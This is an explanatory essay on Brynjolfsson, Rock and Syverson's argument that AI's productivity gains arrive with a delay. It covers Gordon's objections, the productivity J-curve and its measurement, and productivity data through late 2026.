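# Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on AI and the modern productivity paradox

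## What was the puzzle, and why did the authors blame delay?

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* in 2017, when machine learning was improving quickly but productivity in rich countries was growing at about half its earlier pace. They argued that these two facts are compatible. In their view, a technology with very wide uses needs years of further investment and reorganisation before it raises output, so its promise is clear long before any gain appears in national statistics.

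The three presented a preliminary draft in September 2017 at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. They issued it as an NBER working paper the same year and published a lightly revised version in May 2019 as a chapter of the book *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The argument hardly changed, though some of the wording became more careful. In the draft's abstract they wrote that most national statistics "will fail" to capture the technology's full benefits, which they changed to "could fail" in the working paper.

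### The terms

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. It can grow because each worker has more equipment (capital deepening), because workers have more schooling, or because firms get more out of the same people and machines. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is meant to capture improvements that more labour and capital cannot explain. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour earns two-thirds of income and capital one-third. Labour productivity then grows by about 2%, and TFP by 3 − 0.67 − 1 = 1.33%. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes whatever nobody measured, which is why the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956.

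Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their definition of a general purpose technology from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The steam engine is a standard example. Its first important job was pumping water out of coal mines, but it led to new factory machinery, steamships and railways, and the railways needed standard time to keep to their schedules.

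Intangible capital is the lasting productive assets that have no physical form, such as a redesigned process, a trained workforce or a data set. A firm pays for these once and profits for years, as it does with a machine, but accountants commonly leave them off the balance sheet.

### The puzzle in numbers

In 1987 Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate at MIT, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David (2000) recalled in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the remark became the leading economic puzzle of its day almost overnight. It is now called the Solow paradox, and people still cite it. Bove (2026) applied it to this year's AI in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*.

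Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw the paradox returning in 2017. On ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled photographs, the best software's error rate fell from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016 and 2.2% in 2017, compared with about 5% for people. The error rate on a standard speech recognition test fell from 8.5% to 5.5% in one year.

Over roughly the same period, US labour productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% a year in 2005–2016. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the first rate and about 54 at the second. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had data, and the average across countries fell from 2.3% to 1.1%. The financial crisis was at most a secondary cause, because 28 of the 30 countries still show a slowdown when 2008 and 2009 are left out. Government forecasters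 had begun to treat slow growth as normal. Between 2016 and 2017, the US Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast for productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 1.5%, which implied almost $600 billion less annual output by the end of the decade.

### False hopes, and Robert Gordon's case

The simplest of the four explanations the authors consider is that the optimists were wrong about the technology. Many earlier technological forecasts had proved too optimistic. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, supersonic airliners entered service but were later retired, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

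Robert Gordon of Northwestern University has developed this view most fully. In *Secular Stagnation* (2015), he divided American growth since 1920 into five periods. His figures cover the total economy and use slightly different dates, so they do not exactly match the ones above.

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Growth of TFP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1950 | 2.97 | 2.17 |
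| 1950–1972 | 2.65 | 1.79 |
| 1972–1996 | 1.38 | 0.52 |
| 1996–2004 | 2.51 | 1.43 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.22 | 0.54 |

Gordon attributes the first two rows to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and the telephone. He accepts that these took decades to pay off. The first power station opened in 1882, but electric machinery transformed factories only in the 1920s. He accepts that computers started slowly too. But in his reading, their delayed payoff has already happened. It lasted eight years, from 1996 to 2004, when firms connected computers to the internet. So he sees no reason for optimists to expect another payoff from computers on the grounds of delay.

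He supports this with signs that the change in business methods was complete. By 2005 offices had web-linked computers with flat screens, and they looked much the same a decade later. Large retailers had already rebuilt their supply chains and installed barcode scanners. Other indicators peaked in the late 1990s and then declined. Computer prices, adjusted for performance, fell by 14% a year in 1998–1999 and by 1% in 2014. The share of workers employed by firms no more than five years old fell from 19.2% in 1982 to 10.7% in 2011.

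Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, argues that computers delivered much less growth than electricity because their effects were narrower. The older inventions changed nearly everything people do, from heating a house to surviving infancy, and supported five decades of fast growth. Digital technology transformed the office but did much less for construction, mining, manufacturing, health care or education. Gordon grants that inventors are busy, with American patents rising by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, but he cites work by Nicholas Bloom and others showing that it now takes about 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule. He calls AI's effect evolutionary, noting that telephone menus with voice recognition and Amazon's book recommendations had been replacing workers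 gradually for two decades.

The view still has defenders. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, also counts only one brief burst of US productivity growth since the 1970s and expects AI to fall short of it. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a later disagreement between Gordon and Brynjolfsson, in which Gordon doubted that growth would reach 1.8% a year through the 2020s.

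Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that one decade's productivity growth is a very poor guide to the next decade's, and that informed investors were betting on large gains. The first point is a good answer to anyone who simply extends the trend line, but a weaker one to Gordon, who explains the trend by arguing that digital tools affect a narrow range of human activity. His argument depends most on the claim that AI is a late stage of the computer revolution. If so, the productivity record of 2004–2014 is evidence about AI, but it is much less relevant if AI is a general purpose technology in its own right.

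Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Some innovations raise growth only while they spread, whereas general purpose technologies have long-lasting effects on growth. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general purpose technology, which counts against Gordon's view but is not conclusive.

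### Mismeasurement and wasteful rivalry

Perhaps statisticians missed productivity gains that had already happened. People spend a lot of time on smartphones, social networks and downloadable media but pay little for them, so these products add little to GDP however much people value them. Multinationals also book profits abroad that they earned in the US, which lowers measured US output.

Gordon and his opponents both reject mismeasurement as an explanation for the slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson cite four studies, using different methods and data, that find it is not the main cause; Syverson wrote one of them. Gordon adds an argument from timing. In his data, US productivity growth fell by 1.11 percentage points after 1970, rose by 0.88 after 1996 and fell by 1.45 after 2006. For measurement error to produce this pattern, statisticians would have had to get worse at measuring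 productivity, then better, then worse again, but their methods stayed fairly constant.

Measurement error is also too small to explain the whole slowdown. According to Gordon's summary of the research, most estimates of what free internet services are worth to consumers would offset less than 0.1 percentage points of the slowdown after 2006. The largest plausible estimate would offset 0.6 points, which still leaves more than half unexplained. Correcting the prices of computing equipment makes the slowdown in business productivity about 0.3 points worse. Radio, refrigeration and running water also gave people benefits outside GDP, so a fair comparison would have to raise growth rates for earlier decades too.

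The third explanation is that firms can use up a large part of AI's benefit by spending heavily to take gains from each other or to keep rivals out. When the paper came out, two of the most profitable uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and trading securities automatically, and in both, much of what one firm wins another loses. The authors found indirect support for this explanation. The most productive firms were pulling away from average firms in the same industry, gaps in profit margins had widened, and a few "superstar" companies were gaining market share.

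They did not think this explanation was enough, because unequal gains still raise the average. To flatten productivity growth across whole economies, the waste would have to be nearly as large as the benefit, and nobody had shown waste close to that size.

### Why a technology can take decades to pay

The fourth explanation, delay, allows both the optimism about new technology and the weak productivity figures to be right. Investors price in what a technology may do, while productivity statistics measure what firms have already done. The two roughly agree when technology changes at a steady pace, but they can diverge for years when something large and new arrives. The authors ranked delay first partly for this reason. False hopes and mismeasurement each require one half of the evidence to be wrong, and wasteful rivalry requires an implausible amount of waste. The authors argued from elimination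 and fit, and did not estimate how much of the slowdown each explanation accounts for.

They give two sources of delay. One is the time it takes for new equipment to become a large enough part of the economy to matter. Computers didn't reach their long-run level of about 5% of the equipment that American businesses own until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years earlier, their share was half that. So Solow made his remark just as computers were becoming common. AI was at a much earlier stage in 2016. They put worldwide investment in private AI companies that year at a little over $5 billion, equal to roughly 0.03% of US GDP, which was too small to expect an effect in national statistics, whatever the technology's merits.

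The other source of delay is complementary investment, which is spending on the processes, skills and organisation that a new technology needs before it can raise productivity. Firms first have to find out which complements they need, and some do not exist yet. The authors expect complementary investment to take longer than building up the equipment, and most of their historical evidence is about this investment.

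Factory electrification is the classic case, which David made famous in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in the early 1880s, but at the end of the decade electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. The share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass 50% until the 1920s. At least half of manufacturing plants had no electricity until 1919.

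Slow adoption accounted for only part of the delay, because early adopters gained rather little. Under group drive, factories used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. This saved some money on power, but the building's layout stayed the same, and the owner had added new capital on top of old. The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work and run materials past them on an assembly line. David found that the spread of these motors was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing TFP between 1919 and 1929.

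The new layout seems obvious in hindsight, but it took up to thirty years to become common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues borrow the management scholar Rebecca Henderson's explanation that established firms organise themselves around the old method and are so good at it that they fail to see the new one or cannot absorb it.

*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994 and compared growth in their computer use with growth in their productivity. Over one-year intervals, computers contributed about as much as any normal investment would. Over intervals of five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to slow changes in business processes. Firms' spending is consistent with this explanation, since a company installing a large planning system almost always spends several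 times more on redesign and training than on hardware and software.

The 2019 chapter describes these benefits as peaking after about seven years. But seven years is also the longest interval that data from 1987 to 1994 allow, so the benefits may have kept growing. Longer intervals also tend to dilute errors in measuring computer use, which could account for part of the rise.

Retail shows the same delay across a whole industry. In the late 1990s, many people expected online shopping to transform the sector, but Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put its share of US retail sales in 1999 at 0.2%. Over the next two decades, the biggest change in retailing was the growth of warehouse stores and supercentres. Online sellers needed warehouses and delivery networks, older retailers had to rework their processes, and customers had to change their habits. The online share took about twenty years to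 approach 10%. Gordon cites nearly the same number, 8.5% in early 2017, as a sign of how little Amazon had changed retailing. Both readings are fair, because the share grew more than fortyfold in 18 years but was too small for most of that time to move the national average.

### How far the analogy carries

The authors chose three technologies already known to have succeeded, which weakens the cases as evidence. In hindsight, any slow period before a success looks like a delay. An enthusiast for nuclear power in 1965 could have used the same argument about complements and patience to predict power too cheap to meter, and would have been wrong. During the wait, productivity statistics look much the same whether a technology will succeed slowly or fail. The historical cases therefore show that a large gain can follow a long wait, but not how often it does.

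David, who did the most to popularise the comparison between the electric dynamo and the computer, used it in 1989–1990 to argue that it was too early to be disappointed by computers. He denied that the comparison predicted a later surge in productivity, and wrote that there is "nothing foreordained" about how such a technology spreads, because that depends on future private decisions and public policy. Firms can also waste resources on approaches that lead nowhere.

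David did defend the comparison against the objection that computers became cheap so much faster than electricity that the two timetables have nothing in common. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, but by 10% a year in 1912–1920, and by one estimate the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–1993. He also argued that the pace of change depends on how hard it is to alter everything around the new machine, since a factory still has to be redesigned even when equipment gets cheaper.

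Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the risk, citing evidence that most firms' attempts at a transformation on this scale fail, and that among firms more than five years old, some firms' productivity gains are offset by others' losses. They answer Gordon directly with a second historical pattern. After electric motors and combustion engines arrived, US productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, sped up from 1915 to 1924 and slowed from 1924 to 1932. It then grew by 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. The record since 1970 looks similar up to the slowdown after 2004, so AI might bring a second wave. They add that the earlier surge is "no guarantee" of another. It is a single precedent, and a somewhat awkward one, because the US was also recovering from the Great Depression after 1933. Still, it weakens the inference that because the 1995–2004 boom ended, the technology behind it was spent.

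Delay can explain why AI had not raised productivity growth by 2016, but not why growth had fallen from 2.8% to 1.3%. Gordon's account of a computer boom running out remains the more natural explanation for that fall. The authors do show how a new technology can lower measured growth, because firms pay people to build intangible capital that statisticians do not count as output. In 2017 this effect was small. From an estimate that $80 billion was invested in driverless cars between 2014 and 2017, they calculated that this investment might have lowered measured labour productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with a slowdown of 1.5 points.

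## How can investing in AI first lower measured productivity and later raise it?

The argument about delay combines two separate claims. Real gains can come late, as they did with factory electrification. Statistics can also misstate the gains while firms are still building intangible capital, even if every investment paid off on schedule. The productivity J-curve describes only this measurement error.

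Suppose a company has 100 employees and moves 10 of them for a year to redesign its work around a new AI system. It sells 10% less while paying for the same hours, so its measured labour productivity falls by 10%. Statisticians would have counted a machine built by those 10 people as investment, which is part of output, but they don't count the new process, even though they count the hours spent creating it. A year later, all 100 employees are back at their old jobs, and the new process lets them sell 10% more than at the start. Measured productivity rises by 22%, from 90% to 110% of its original level. The accounts show no new capital to explain the rise, so economists attribute it to total factor productivity (TFP), although part of it is the return on an asset the company paid for a year earlier.

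Measured productivity growth is too low at first, when the accounts omit some output, and too high later, when they omit an input. The economist Larry Summers suggested the name "J-curve" by analogy with international trade, where a country's trade balance often worsens after a devaluation before it improves.

### The formula

Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote this as an equation in their 2017 paper. Y is measured output, K is the stock of unmeasured capital, and I is the year's unmeasured investment. Each unit of K earns r a year, and each unit of I costs z. K and I grow at rates g_K and g_I.

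measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (rK/Y)·g_K − (zI/Y)·g_I

The K term is growth that hidden capital produced but economists credit to TFP. The I term is output growth that statisticians miss. Measured growth is too low when the I term is larger than the K term.

Both terms depend on growth rates as well as amounts. A country could put a large share of its income into hidden capital every year and still have roughly accurate figures for productivity growth, because its measured GDP would be too low by a similar proportion each year.

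Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson illustrate the formula with an invented economy in which r is 0.12 and z is 0.3. Output starts at 10,000 and grows by 5% a year. Hidden investment rises from 1 to 250 by year 5, then falls to zero by year 12. They give these inputs and plot the curve but don't list the errors, so the last two columns below show errors calculated here from their inputs in two ways.

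| Year | Hidden investment (I) | Hidden capital (K) | Error in TFP growth, from levels and growth rates (points) | Error in TFP growth, from yearly changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 160 | 265 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 220 | 485 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| 6 | 220 | 955 | +0.32 | +0.28 |
| 7 | 140 | 1,095 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,265 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
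| 12 | 0 | 1,275 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

In year 1, hidden capital is 25 and has grown by 150%, so the K term is 0.12 × 25 ÷ 10,500 × 150%, or 0.04 points. Hidden investment is 15 and has grown by 1,400%, so the I term is 0.3 × 15 ÷ 10,500 × 1,400%, or 0.60 points. Measured growth is therefore 0.56 points too low.

That calculation exaggerates the early dip. The formula is exact only for small changes, and here it multiplies the new, much larger level of investment by a growth rate calculated from the tiny old level. The last column avoids this by using the changes themselves. Investment rose by 14, so missing output rose by 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. Capital rose by 15 and added 0.12 × 15 = 1.8. The difference is 2.4 on an output of 10,000, or 0.02 points. Both columns are J-shaped, but in the last column the dip stays below 0.1 points, while the later overstatement peaks at 0.3.

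The error turns positive in year 4 because hidden investment, though still rising, is growing more slowly. Hidden capital grows by 220 that year, which adds 0.12 × 220 = 26.4 to measured output, while hidden investment grows by only 60, which adds 0.3 × 60 = 18 to the output that statisticians miss.

### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Applying the formula to a real economy requires a value for assets that nobody records. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred this value from the stock market in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021, first circulated in 2018). If investors consistently value companies at $2 for each dollar of a certain kind of recorded capital (an intangible multiplier of 2), the extra dollar may be the value of processes, skills and data that came with that capital.

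*The Productivity J-Curve* estimates hidden capital by comparing companies' market values with their holdings of different kinds of capital. Syverson (2022) summarised the results in slides for a talk of the same name. Investors valued each dollar of ordinary assets at about a dollar, both in comparisons between companies and within the same companies over time. The paper estimates that they valued each dollar of research and development (R&D) at about $1.50 to $2.80, which implies between $0.50 and $1.80 of hidden capital for each dollar of R&D.

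Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no comparable company data on computer hardware and software, so they assumed a multiplier of 10 for both. They based it on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. That estimate had a standard error of $4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $4 to $20. A multiplier of 10 implies nine unrecorded dollars for every recorded one, so the largest corrections in the paper depend on an assumed number with a wide margin of error. They also ran the calculation with multipliers of 5, 3 and 2.

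They then simplified the formula by assuming that the hidden capital stock grows as fast as the measured one. They also allowed for the fact that economists usually count whatever income does not go to labour as the return on measured capital, which hides the earnings of intangible capital inside it. The result is:

true TFP growth = (1 − η)·(measured TFP growth) + η·(g_I − g_K)

Here η is hidden investment as a share of total output (including hidden investment), and g_K is now the growth of measured capital. Suppose η is 5%, measured TFP grows by 1% and measured capital grows by 4%. If hidden investment grows by 12%, true TFP growth is 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35%, so the measured figure is too low. If hidden investment grows by 1%, true TFP growth is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80%, so the measured figure is too high.

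The correction to TFP growth depends heavily on the difference between g_I and g_K. For example, R&D has a multiplier well above 1, but correcting for the hidden investment that goes with it barely changes TFP growth. American R&D investment rates have been stable for decades, so that hidden investment has grown about as fast as the capital stock.

### The correction makes the slowdown worse

After correcting for hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the difference. In Syverson's breakdown for 2016, software adds 12.4% and hardware 3.7%, reflecting errors that built up over almost 50 years. Hardware had already entered the later half of the J-curve, in which official figures overstate growth, but it was less clear whether software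 had.

These corrections make the productivity slowdown after 2004 larger, so they don't explain any of it. Annual growth slowed by 1.23 percentage points in the official figures and by 1.49 after the correction.

The correction deepens the slowdown by 0.26 points because official statistics missed more growth during the preceding boom than during the slowdown itself. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2017, the gap between corrected and official TFP levels widened from 11.3% to 15.9%, so official growth was about 0.3 points a year too low. During the boom, it must have been too low by almost 0.6 points a year.

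Syverson said in his talk that measurement error can explain the slowdown only if the error changed in the right direction around 2004. "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" rejected mismeasurement as the main explanation in 2017, and this result supports that conclusion. It also means that the J-curve, at least for computers, doesn't support the argument that the slowdown was an illusion. If delay explains the weak growth after 2004, it must be because real gains had not yet arrived.

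### How much AI investment was hidden?

The paper's estimate for AI is more speculative. It puts hidden investment associated with AI at $107 billion, a little over half a percent of US GDP at the time. That is 2.7 to 4.1 times measured spending on AI, which implies that measured spending was about $26–40 billion.

That is an error in the level of GDP, and its effect on growth depends on how quickly it appeared. If hidden investment had risen from zero to $107 billion in a single year, measured growth that year would have been about half a point too low. Spread over five years, the same rise would have lowered measured growth by about 0.1 points a year. If hidden investment had then stayed at $107 billion, it would have stopped lowering measured growth, and the capital it had built would have begun to raise it. The estimate is too small, and gives too little information about timing, to account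 for a slowdown of more than a point a year that began in the mid-2000s.

Syverson made a similar calculation for Australia in 2022. He used an estimate of $1.9 billion for AI investment that year from the market research firm IDC and assumed $5 of hidden investment for each measured dollar. This gave $9.5 billion of hidden investment, which would make true GDP 0.4% higher than the official figure. IDC expected AI investment to grow by 24% a year. If hidden investment grew at the same rate, official figures would understate the next year's growth by 0.1 percentage points, leaving aside any return on hidden capital. Syverson thought AI investment before 2020 was probably too small to affect any country's national figures.

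Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have also assumed different ratios. In the 2019 version of their first paper, they thought the ratio for AI's intangible capital could plausibly be at least as high as the roughly ten to one they associated with computer hardware. The J-curve paper's range for AI goes up to 4.1, and Syverson used 5. For the same recorded spending, a ratio of ten gives more than three times as much hidden investment as a ratio of three.

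### Does a high share price mean hidden capital?

A company can be worth more than its recorded assets because it has few competitors. Investors will pay for a dominant search engine's future profits whether or not those profits come from well-designed processes. Share prices can also rise in a bubble, or because investors have become willing to accept lower returns. In each case, the method would count intangible capital that nobody had built. The estimated η would be too large, which would exaggerate both halves of the J-curve.

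Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the stock market values intangible capital properly only if markets are efficient. They support their reading with evidence that companies combining computers with a particular set of organisational practices were more productive, and that their market values were disproportionately higher than those of companies with only the computers or only the practices. One would expect this if the practices were a real asset. The market also valued ordinary assets dollar for dollar, which supports their reading because a market-wide bubble should have raised those values too.

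Neither point rules out a problem specific to technology companies. A company with a great deal of software may also have an unusually strong market position, and it is hard to separate the two effects in a regression on market value. Measuring the spending directly is a better check. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure what firms spent on software, R&D, design, training and organisation. They found a J-curve in individual firms without relying on share prices. They also found that companies often record such spending as purchases of everyday inputs, so it isn't counted as investment.

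The constant multiplier is a separate weakness. To address it, the paper reports results for multipliers of 10, 5, 3 and 2, which tests how much the size of the multiplier matters. But each multiplier stays fixed for the whole period, and the formula is sensitive to changes over time. If the true multiplier rose from 10 to 11, hidden investment per recorded dollar would rise from $9 to $10, an 11% increase that would not appear in the software spending data. If software instead became easier to install, hidden investment grew more slowly than the paper assumes, and official growth was closer to the truth.

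### The same test in five countries

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, repeated the exercise for France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used data on listed companies from 2006 to 2020 to relate each company's market value, including debt, to its buildings, machinery, R&D, software and organisational capital. They estimated a multiplier for software, whereas the original study assumed one.

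They find larger errors in American productivity growth than the original paper did. Software alone made official TFP growth up to 1.4 percentage points a year too low, compared with a peak of 0.7 points after 2006 in the original paper. With R&D and organisational capital included, the error reached 1.6 points in 2019. R&D again contributed little, at most 0.4 points.

The errors were much smaller elsewhere. For software, they stayed below 0.4 points in Germany and the UK for most of the period, and the French and Japanese curves were nearly flat. The curve for British organisational capital came closest to a full J-curve, with growth understated by up to 0.8 points and then overstated after 2018. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese companies rely on software developed at great expense in the US and have been reluctant to undertake costly reorganisation. If so, the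 US lead in productivity growth is wider than official figures show.

The software estimates warrant caution because the researchers did not observe how much software each company owned. They multiplied each company's total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two companies with equal total assets in the same industry therefore get the same figure, even if one uses custom software and the other keeps paper records. They then added an allowance for subscription software, which they set at 3% of overhead costs in all five countries based on a Japanese survey. The software multiplier may therefore partly reflect the high market value of large companies in software-heavy industries.

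Some countries' multipliers were below 1, which would imply negative hidden investment. The researchers treated these as anomalies and replaced them with estimates from all five countries combined. Their conclusions also held when they instead set these multipliers to 1, meaning no hidden investment. However, both approaches discard the results that fit the theory worst.

Bounfour and colleagues also say that the slowdown of the 2010s may have been overstated. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original paper, because their data start in 2006 and so can't show how large the error was during the boom that ended in 2004. If official figures understated growth by even more during the boom than in the 2010s, they also understated the slowdown. The US curve in the new study stays below zero for almost the whole period, so it contains the early half of a J-curve, when official growth is too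 low, but no sustained later half, when hidden investment pays off and official growth is too high.

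## Has AI shown up in productivity by late 2026?

By late 2026, US labour productivity was growing much faster than the pace that puzzled Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson in 2017. Their paper put growth at 1.3% a year for 2005–2016. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the BLS's November release, reports that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–2019.

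Total factor productivity (TFP) has picked up much less. According to the BLS, it grew by 1.5% in 2024 but by only 0.8% in 2025 (*Total Factor Productivity*, 2026). Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compared three periods using data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Growth of TFP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
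| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point between the last two rows, and TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Li attributes much of the rest to more capital per worker and heavier use of firms' existing workers and machines. Together these contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their contribution in 2005–2022.

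Output rises without any improvement in technology when staff work harder each hour and machines run longer each week. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimate this effect and subtract it from their *Total Factor Productivity* series. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the series rose by 1.1% before this adjustment and fell by 0.42% after it. The adjustment is rough, so the fall doesn't mean that technology got worse, but it makes the pickup in productivity look less like a technological boom.

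### What started the pickup?

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence. The economists, who are on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They also think AI will probably have large and persistent effects later, so their finding is compatible with the argument that AI's gains are delayed. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, accepts their conclusion and also expects later gains.

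Syverson, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, reads the timing in a similar way. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, Syverson (2026) dates the faster growth from mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. He notes that the acceleration began as Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates during the pandemic. But the timing is evidence only against AI as the sole original cause. By 2025, AI spending was large enough to stand out in national investment figures, and Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now even if something else came first.

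The pandemic explanation fits 2022 better than 2026, since job changes have become rare again. A Wells Fargo economist told Marketplace in *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that the lack of movement may now be holding productivity back, because fewer people are finding jobs that suit their skills. Another economist in the article pointed to weak hiring, which has slowed the growth of hours worked while output has kept rising. Productivity growth is by definition output growing faster than hours, so this doesn't explain how firms are producing more with hardly any extra hours.

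AI could also be raising labour productivity through investment alone. Data centres and their chips increase the average capital per American worker, which raises output per hour even if the technology hasn't yet made the rest of the economy more efficient. If so, the statistics reflect spending on AI, but any gain from using it is still hard to find.

### Have the industries using AI sped up?

If AI were already driving national growth, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared each sector's AI adoption in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth since before the pandemic. He found a positive relationship, but too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakens the relationship because its productivity accelerated a great deal even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles,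 but Syverson concedes that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is statistically risky.

Li found less evidence of an effect from AI. Of the four industries with the highest adoption rates (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services increased its contribution to growth by more than other industries did. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, also found that a few industries account for most of the national gain. Industries with more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the change in their contributions to the total.

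By contrast, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows productivity in that sector growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. This measures growth within the sector, while Li measures how much the sector's contribution to national growth, which also depends on its size, has changed since 2006–2019. On either measure, the sector is an awkward test because some of its growth may come from selling AI rather than using it. It includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues note that firms producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

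The industry comparisons suggest that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, but they can't rule out measurement error. The industries adopting AI fastest are probably also building the most unrecorded intangible capital. If so, official figures understate growth most in the industries where AI contributes most, which would weaken the correlation between AI adoption and measured productivity growth.

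### Brynjolfsson's case that the payoff has begun

Brynjolfsson reads the recent data more optimistically. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He argued that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". His main evidence was a revision that removed about 400,000 jobs from the payroll figures while output stayed strong, which means the same output had taken less labour. He also pointed to weaker hiring of junior staff in jobs exposed to AI. But he cautioned that productivity figures are volatile and that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

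He was right about the revision. The BLS reduced its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and left output unchanged. But the final figures for 2025 were still lower than his estimate. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) gives the BLS's numbers as 2.1% for the annual average and 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, both of which are good by the standards of the 2010s.

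The J-curve itself creates a bigger problem for his reading. Economists count the returns on hidden capital as part of TFP, so a harvest should be at least as visible in TFP as in output per hour. But in Li's figures, growth in output per hour has risen by one percentage point and TFP growth by only a fifth of a point. The BLS's measure of TFP growth almost halved in the year that Brynjolfsson was describing.

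He could reply that some firms are already getting returns from AI while others are still investing in it, so the two measurement errors partly cancel out. That may well be true, but then the national figures don't show which phase the economy is in. Syverson thinks it is too early to place AI on the J-curve with much precision.

### What firms report

Evidence from individual companies avoids some of these problems. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives at representative samples of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous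 three years, though on average they expected gains over the next three.

The 70% can overstate how far AI has spread, since a company counts as a user even if only a few people there use a chatbot. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most American firms use AI either lightly or not at all. Light use would be enough to explain a small effect, without a long reorganisation or faulty statistics. But light use is also what one would expect near the start of a long delay, as with factory electrification in the 1890s. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, and an executive whose staff are redesigning a process probably wouldn't report that work as higher productivity.

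The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found in a study of earnings calls that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity. This is weaker evidence than an anonymous survey, because executives have a reason to tell shareholders that an expensive technology is working.

### A J-curve in American factories

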